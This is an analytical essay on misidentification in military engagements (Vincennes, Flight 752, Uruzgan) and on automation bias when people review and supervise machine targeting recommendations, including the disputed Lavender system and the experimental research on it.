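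General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought scenario fulfilment was the most reasonable explanation. Fogarty's report also offers simpler ones, such as that the coordinator confused the range and height figures, or read out only ranges, which listeners took for heights. A count of "eleven, ten, nine" miles would sound like a descent to anyone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet. Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

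Later testimony could not settle the matter because some witnesses were recalling moments after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles, which investigators matched to the wreck as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

The crew had also reported the climb in its radio warnings, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Together, these figures were good evidence against a descent, but nobody had the job of comparing them.

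### How long the captain had

Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the boats and the jammed gun. Headquarters had agreed that the ship could fire after a warning, but Rogers let the aircraft come closer than the planned 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he made it.

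Rogers relied on a trusted officer to assess the air threat. That officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters, and a less experienced officer had taken over the job of coordinating the ship's air defence. The trusted officer had a console that showed the aircraft's height but did not check it, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the question, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. In his endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe also argued that the crew would have treated the contact as a threat without the F-14 label.

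Crowe may be right about what this crew would have done, but most of the other clues were poor evidence of whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

| Clue | Why an airliner could produce it too |
|---|---|
| It took off from a military airfield | Civilians used the same airfield, with ten flights scheduled that day |
| It flew straight towards the ship | The cruiser had moved to within a mile of the airway's centreline |
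| It was three or four miles off the centreline | The airway was 20 miles wide |
| It did not answer warnings | Some went out on a military frequency, and those on the civilian distress frequency did not make clear which aircraft they meant |
| The ship detected no radar from it | A climbing airliner's weather radar was hard to detect, and an F-14 could fly with its radar off |

Unlike the other clues, the Mode 2 reply and the descent were things an airliner on this route should not have produced. They therefore deserved the most careful checking, and both reports were false. The other clues added little, however many there were.

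The crew of the Sides saw the same aircraft. Some of its operators judged it to be a commercial flight, and its captain decided that it was no threat. The evidence therefore allowed another reading, but comparing the two crews is unfair because the Sides was outside the gunfight and the aircraft was passing it at a distance.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Aegis radar accurately measured Flight 655's position, speed and height, and the system's main computer recorded only the civilian-compatible Mode 3 code. Fogarty concluded that Captain Rogers might not have fired if this had been his only source of information. People often go further and claim that Aegis "correctly identified" the aircraft and that the ship's crew ignored the result.

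Operators assigned the aircraft's identity on the Aegis display. One entered "unknown assumed enemy", and another later tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens that the senior officers watched. The system itself never classified the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to recognise aircraft types.

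Those large screens did not show altitude in real time. An officer had to look down at a small read-out to find it, and needed at least two readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The IFF indicator also displayed a reply from the wrong place without making this obvious. The sensors worked as designed, but the displays were poorly suited to this decision. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF setting that would follow the selected track. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending".

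According to leaks from the inquiry reported in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the crew was at fault. Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor.

### Flight 752: a picture turned by 105 degrees

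The Vincennes crew misread good radar data, but the Iranian missile crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 probably had a display that showed the wrong direction from the start. The crew fired on 8 January 2020, soon after the plane left Tehran, and killed 176 people, 55 of them Canadians, according to *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021). Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq about four hours earlier and was expecting a US counterattack.

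In its final report, Iran blames the operator of a mobile missile launcher, who reportedly moved it at 04:54 local time and failed to realign its direction system, leaving it wrong by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report gave 107 degrees (Binnie, *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*). Such an error shifts every bearing by the same amount, so an aircraft to the southeast, at 135 degrees, would appear at 240 degrees, roughly southwest, in the direction of Iraq. Its distance, speed and height would still be correct.

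According to Iran, the operator began analysing the contact at 06:13:56 and tried to report it 23 seconds later, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. The operator fired without permission 20 seconds after trying to report the contact, and fired again 30 seconds later.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts part of this. Using public and classified information, its investigators found the misalignment plausible and thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. They knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that the operator fired without approval. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to send a message, and they found no evidence of jamming. If the link did fail, they thought an overloaded network or command staff might explain it.

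The Canadian team did not accept that one operator's mistakes alone explained the shootdown. Nine airliners had left the airport earlier that morning, four of them after the reported move. On a misaligned display, these flights would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator should have asked commanders about them, and the team thought commanders had very likely missed several chances to notice the error.

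This argument depends partly on when the launcher was switched on. Iran maintains that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If so, its operator would not have seen the earlier departures. The Canadian team considered standby unlikely during such a high alert, but it published no recording that settles the matter, and only Iran has full access to the evidence and witnesses.

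The criticism of Iran's senior commanders is stronger because it does not depend on the standby claim. They placed missile launchers near an international airport and left the airspace open. The only safeguard that applied to this flight was military clearance before departure. Flight 752 had that clearance, so part of the military knew an airliner was about to leave, but the launcher's operator still fired at it.

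### Uruzgan: hours of watching

More time helps only if people use it to test their first judgment. On 21 February 2010, the crew of a US Predator drone watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for hours before US aircraft attacked them. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The US ground commander believed the passengers were insurgents trying to attack a special forces team from the side. The strike killed up to 23 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

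An AC-130 gunship was also watching at first. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on investigation testimony, says the gunship's crew warned at 05:31 that the aircraft was running out of fuel. The controller with the ground team wanted an attack and stressed that positive identification was needed before aircraft could drop bombs. The ground commander decided to wait because the vehicles were still too far away. The gunship soon left, and the Predator crew kept watching.

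That exchange made it easy for observers to look for facts that would permit a strike, such as a weapon that would help establish a threat, and to see a child as an obstacle to the strike. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation found that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force. Observers had seen two children near the vehicles, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

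Watching for longer can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a convoy is hostile, then sees ten ambiguous events, such as people getting out of a truck. Each event is equally likely from civilians and fighters, so the odds should not change. But if the observer treats each one as 1.5 times as likely from fighters as from civilians, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. The observer now puts the odds that the convoy is hostile at nearly 6 to 1, although the events provided no evidence either way.

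McHale's report also blamed ground commanders and their command posts, so a different drone crew might not have prevented the attack. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers and ordered a review of training.

### Kuwait: what is still unconfirmed

Much less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, which a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes a former US fighter pilot who found the incident puzzling. A pilot who receives no friendly IFF reply should normally try to identify the aircraft by eye, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

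In June, the report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three F-15Es was still uncorroborated. That month, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) described a new claim by three Iranian pilots, who told state television that their low-level raid on a US camp in Kuwait had confused the defenders. They placed the raid on the second day of the war, but CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) puts the shootdowns at 7:03 a.m. Kuwaiti time on the third day. An Iranian raid could have led a Kuwaiti pilot to expect enemy jets, but there is no public evidence of what that pilot saw or believed.

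### What the Navy tested after the Vincennes

Fogarty recommended research into stress on crews of complex warships. The Navy then started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, or TADMUS, which studied displays and training. Much of the work used a simulated six-station combat information centre modelled on an Aegis cruiser's.

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) first tested experienced officers with existing equipment in crowded coastal scenarios, and found that they periodically lost track of the situation. The researchers then built a prototype display around how such officers think. It plotted a contact's movements and height over time to help officers recognise patterns. It also listed the evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions behind it, to help them examine their explanation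 of what the contact was doing.

Eight expert Navy teams worked through scenarios with their existing system alone and with the prototype added. Morrison and colleagues found that, with the prototype, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

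These results are encouraging, but the test was small, with only eight teams in a simulator, and the researchers were evaluating their own design. The three measures also leave out the error made on the Vincennes. A crew could defend itself better against real threats and still fire at as many airliners as before. Researchers would need to test for this by running scenarios with many harmless aircraft that behave suspiciously and counting the mistaken shots.

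In their training research, Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson taught officers to state their story about a contact, look for evidence that conflicted with it, and examine the assumptions needed to explain the conflict away. Officers who took the training noticed more conflicting evidence and proposed more alternative explanations than those who did not.

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to change how they coordinated as their workload rose, including by passing on information before anyone asked for it. These teams improved and outperformed a control group. Another team-training experiment also found a benefit but could not establish that the level of stress affected performance. The simulated stress may have been too mild, since participants in a laboratory know they are not in danger.

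Seven years into the programme, Johnston, Paris and Smith were still planning how to study the displays and training together (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). The results from studying each separately therefore do not show how well a crew would perform with both.

### Making a crew look for contrary evidence

A crew should know in advance which readings would contradict its judgment that a contact is hostile. For a suspected air attack near an airway, one is a steady climb. The officer advising the captain should ask for two heights and the time of each, then state whether the aircraft is rising or falling. If someone has reported a descent, a different person should take these readings from a different console. Saying "height 12,000 feet, range 12 miles" in full prevents listeners from confusing height with range.

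Every identity report should include its source and age. The captain knows what to check after hearing "possible F-14, one Mode 2 reply three minutes ago, not repeated", but "F-14" alone sounds certain. The operator can query the aircraft again with the IFF indicator set to the aircraft's current distance. If a track number changes, the operator should announce the old and new numbers, and everyone following the contact should confirm the new one.

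A missile operator near an airport can compare the track of the first departing aircraft on the display with the direction of the runway. This would make a 105-degree error in the display's orientation obvious. Commanders could forbid firing until the crew had made this check, which the crew needs to repeat whenever the launcher moves.

Commanders should also give one person the job of arguing that the contact is harmless. On the Vincennes, an officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged it by raising a hand. A better procedure would require the crew to say what evidence rules out a commercial aircraft. If the only evidence is a single IFF reply, the crew knows what to check next. During a long drone watch, this person should keep a written list of sightings that do not fit an attack, such as children, and send it directly to the commander who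 will approve the strike.

The Air Force inspector general named confirmation bias and limited communication as causes of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Telling people about the bias probably won't be enough, because someone who misreads a display does not feel biased. Exercises should include contacts that look hostile at first but turn out to be harmless. Fogarty suggested flying some target drones along airliner routes, with civilian IFF codes, during live missile practice.

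These exercises should also include attackers that behave like airliners. Otherwise crews may learn to assume that a suspicious contact is always innocent and read the evidence to fit that assumption instead. Checks also take time, and a crew under missile attack may have only a few seconds. Commanders should decide in advance which reading to repeat if there is time for only one, and have the crew practise until it can do so while still preparing to fire.

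## Weighing a machine's recommendation

The crew of the Vincennes formed a wrong judgment from separate readings and reports. Software can now combine such information and present a conclusion. A decision support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends targets, and leaves the decision to a person, as Maven did for US planners before the strike on Minab. The officer then has to judge the recommendation as well as the target, often without knowing how the software produced it.

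### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms, which psychologists call commission errors (following wrong advice from a machine) and omission errors (missing a problem because the machine raised no alert). For example, an officer might use software that labels vehicles in drone video. If the software labels a bus as a troop carrier, and the officer approves an attack even though passengers are visible at the windows, that is a commission error. If the software doesn't label a truck carrying a rocket launcher, and the officer therefore never looks at the truck, that is an omission error.

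A rule that officers must examine every recommendation could save the bus, but it would not help with the truck, because the software made no recommendation about it. To find omission errors, someone has to search a sample of the material that the software passed over.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. An officer who has seen a system produce one absurd label may ignore its next label, even though it correctly marks a building as a clinic. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as a case of aversion, but the Aegis system never classified Flight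 655 as an airliner, so the crew had no correct classification to reject.

Accepting nearly every recommendation may be an officer's best policy if the aid is right nine times in ten and the officer has no better information, so accepting most recommendations is not in itself bias. To establish either error, a researcher has to know how often the advice is right and what else the person could have checked.

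### The early experiments

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 people a simplified cockpit on a computer screen. The participants steered, managed fuel and watched an automatic system that was supposed to detect engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for half of them and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. The group with constant reliability noticed 33 percent of the system's failures, while the other group noticed 82 percent. When watching the engine was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, which suggests that busy people had moved their attention away from whatever seemed steady.

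Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always correct. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice about six others. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

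Professional experience did not remove the problem seen in students. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false engine-fire warning and shut the engine down, even though their other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

### Why a better aid can hide its errors

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth recommendation has a reason to keep checking. If only one in a thousand is wrong, careful checking almost never finds a mistake, and the reviewer may rarely see what one looks like.

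Suppose an aid is wrong about 10 percent of targets and its reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, so 2 percent of all recommendations go through wrong. Engineers then improve the aid until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time. The reviewer relaxes and catches only 20 percent of the errors, so 1.6 percent of recommendations still go through wrong. The aid's errors have fallen by 80 percent, but the errors that get past the reviewer have fallen by only 20 percent.

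The better aid is still worth having, but testing it and the reviewer separately is dangerous. A commander who assumed the reviewer would still catch 80 percent of errors would expect an error rate of 0.4 percent after review, a quarter of the real figure.

### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft

The largest experiment on military advice, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), tested 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail.

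Each participant completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten scored rounds with ten or seven seconds to answer. Parts of the aircraft were hidden, and in the harder rounds one feature was completely covered. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then keep or change their answer. In a control condition, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

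Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human persuaded them slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but among advisers still in training, the algorithm was more persuasive. The main finding is that people with a little background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits.

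That explanation is plausible, but the measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows who relied on the algorithm most, not who made the most errors by doing so. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an aid described as extensively tested. The falling end of the curve is based on few people, because about three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index that reached almost 0.9.

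### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. Their main results use only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched civilians |
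|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The error rates of 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The adjusted estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent cover only rounds with wrong advice (870 across both groups) and use a statistical model to account for differences in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. Most of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from the choice of rounds rather than the adjustment. If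 half of the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 7.8 percent, and the civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18 percent.

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Their true advantage may be larger, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent, so the cadets probably had more right first answers that wrong advice could change.

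The aversion rates are nearly identical, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. But the counts do not support much of a conclusion. Only about 258 of the cadets' rounds can have contained correct advice, and 229 of those were counted as rejections. Since cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly, most of the correct advice must have agreed with the answer they had already given, so the rejections apparently include cadets who had no reason to change their answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

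The study suggests, but does not claim to prove, that AI education and military training explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets had much more AI background than the civilians, but in the statistical model this background had no measurable effect on whether people followed wrong advice, and the West Point difference remained after controlling for it. The academy's selection of students and the cadets' motivation could also explain the advantage. Cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey, and 236 of the 529 invited did so. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI systems familiar to the public.

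Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5 percent) as for one described as still in training (4.6 percent). The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. The researchers interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given the descriptions, but the researchers had set the accuracy at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no better than the other. A manufacturer's exaggerated test results could mislead cadets in the same way.

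The conditions in this experiment were very different from those in a command post. The cadets were students looking at still pictures, nobody could die, and ten rounds are too few to build the habit of trust that a reliable aid produces over months. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko that surveyed people in the US military, but it asked about their trust in hypothetical AI systems. Researchers still need to give serving officers wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend testing non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers.

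### Lavender

A field case has to fill some of that gap, and the best-known one is disputed. Lavender is a tool that Israeli intelligence used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 revealed it in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with militants, and at one point its list included as many as 37,000 people. Fortune could not verify the officers' account.

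+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* repeats officers' claims that they spent about 20 seconds approving each strike, often checking only that the target was a man, and knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. That figure presumably describes the 37,000 people on the list, which would mean 3,700 were wrongly flagged. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10 percent of Gaza's roughly two million residents, the list would have had some 200,000 names. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second review, and that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with confidence levels as low as 80 percent.

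The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. In a longer statement, which it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says nobody may rely on Lavender alone. An analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

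A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, draws on more than a dozen people and some documents. Three of those people contradicted the military's denial and described a score that estimated how likely a given person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score.

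The Post's sources said vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, a related tool that mainly suggests buildings and other sites, took between three minutes and five hours, longer than the claimed 20 seconds. But the military had originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male.

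Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Post's investigation when they judge the early reports of reviews lasting seconds to be probably wrong. The investigation undermines the claim that reviews generally took 20 seconds, but it also supports the underlying complaint, since confirming that someone is a man cannot take long. The depth of review most likely varied greatly between units and periods. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) likewise finds the press and military accounts partly compatible. A tired analyst on a night shift can perform a token examination even when the written procedure requires an independent one.

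The dispute revived in September 2026 with the documentary "NAZA", which features 24 unnamed Israeli witnesses, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. The film is only partly independent of the original +972 report, because one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote that report. The military responded that the witnesses usually knew only the early intelligence stages and not how strikes were planned and approved, Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. This is a fair objection to what the witnesses say about high-level strategy, but a weaker one to what they say about the quality of the checks, because checking a name is part of the early stage. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would do much to settle the matter, but the military has not published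 any.

Critics also dispute the quality of the information behind these recommendations. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If the critics are right, more careful review would help only if the reviewer looked at evidence from outside the system.

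Even if the officers' account is accurate, much of what they describe may be policy rather than automation bias. An analyst who overlooks contrary evidence because the score is high shows automation bias, but one who checks only a target's sex because superiors require nothing more is following a policy. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and accepted those errors to keep up the pace, they foresaw the resulting deaths, and training analysts to be more sceptical would not have prevented them.

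### Fifty recommendations or a thousand

The pace of such systems changes what human review can achieve. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day, according to the NZ Herald. The number of wrong targets that get through review is the number of recommendations multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the share of those errors that the reviewer misses.

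Suppose that 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and that one reviewer works for eight hours a day.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Wrong | Reviewer catches | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 2.5 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 1,000, if the reviewer is equally effective | 29 seconds | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000, if haste reduces the catch rate | 29 seconds | 50 | 20% | 40 |

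At 50 recommendations a day, one wrong target gets through every two days. At 1,000 a day, 10 get through each day if the reviewer stays equally effective, and 40 if the catch rate falls to 20 percent. To hold the number at one every two days, the reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of errors while spending only 29 seconds on each recommendation. With 20 reviewers, the command could bring the total down to 10 a day, but reducing it further would require them to catch a larger share of errors.

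Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If this reviewer rejects 10 percent of them, that is about five valid targets a day at the lower volume and 95 at the higher. A commander who sees 95 valid targets rejected each day will be tempted to tell the reviewer to trust the software more, and the reviewer will then approve more wrong targets.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** A reviewer who writes down a judgment first can compare it with the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs that made people think first, for instance by committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, though people liked these designs less. The aircraft experiments also asked for a first answer, and the matched civilians still followed wrong advice in about 18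 percent of the rounds that contained it. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helped. The method suits planned strikes, where an analyst can assess the file with the score hidden, but a crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile has no time for it.

**Showing uncertainty.** John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with an aid that diagnosed icing on an aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence in its diagnoses were better at deciding when to follow it than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. This is good evidence for displaying confidence, provided that the displayed confidence is accurate. If a system gives people a score of 80, about 80 of every 100 people with that score should be militants, which can be established only by comparing scores with verified cases. The display should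 also identify the source of each finding. According to the Post, senior Israeli commanders received reports that omitted whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so they could not have adjusted their trust accordingly.

**Requiring an independent source.** Suppose that one in ten of the names a machine recommends is wrong, and that an independent source confirms 90 percent of the right names and 10 percent of the wrong ones. About 1.2 percent of the confirmed names are then wrong. If another source, equally accurate and independent, must also confirm each name, that share falls to about 0.14 percent. If the only check is instead that the target is male, and it passes every right name and 80 percent of the wrong ones, about 8 percent of the approved names are still wrong.

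The source must also be relevant to the right question. The NZ Herald reports that soldiers in Gaza compared photographs of people at home with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A good match showed that they had found the person on the list, but not that the person belonged there. Some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the targets were still active members.

A second reviewer who sees the same screen is not an independent source. In experiments around 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Holding students accountable for their accuracy reduced their errors, but an earlier experiment that tried this with airline pilots found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt personally responsible did better.

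**Seeding known errors.** A supervisor can insert false recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The practice keeps errors from becoming so rare that people stop looking, and it measures the catch rate, which was only an assumption in the arithmetic above. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent.

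The closest experimental test had encouraging results, but it was small. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. Some participants still followed a false diagnosis.

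Seeded errors have to resemble the aid's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes. Some should be silent failures, such as a known launcher that the software leaves unmarked, to test for omission errors. Tests should also include correct advice that looks strange, to check for aversion. On a live system, a technical block must prevent anyone from striking a seeded target, even if every reviewer approves it.

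## Supervising weapons in operation and stopping them

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendation has to act before an attack can happen. The supervisor of a weapon that is already running may have nothing to do for hours, then only seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. People are poor at this job for reasons that training alone cannot remove, yet commanders often count on the supervisor as the last safeguard.

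### Why people who only watch lose track

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in factories and power stations. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable still leave them whatever tasks they could not automate, as Patriot's designers did. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails.

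The first difficulty in supervising a weapon is staying attentive. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

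People who only watch a process also know less about its current state than people who run it by hand, who remember what they have just done and what they expect next. Bainbridge reports that some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. A supervisor who must suddenly take over has no time to do so. Skills also fade without use, and operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge notes the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

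Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). People solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. Some worked without the program, some let it decide everything, and others shared the decision with it, for example by approving or vetoing its choices. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

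People with poorer situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had relied on full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. A person has to compare routes to choose one, but can watch a program choose without comparing them.

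In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
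| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved performance in routine operation but worsened it after a failure. The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments where it did so, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of those experiments measured performance after a failure, so this is weak evidence.

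Other results support this. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people recovered less well from simulated failures when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a task closer to combat. When the computer located and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release, participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those under full automation. This is a reason to leave the release with a person even when the computer does everything before it, but faster monitoring does not prove that participants would have refused a wrong target.

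Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe earlier road research as mixed, with only some studies showing that drivers looked away more when using partial automation. The laboratory work gives good grounds to expect a slow and confused takeover, but commanders should not use it to estimate how many seconds a particular crew will need.

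### The battery and the bomb

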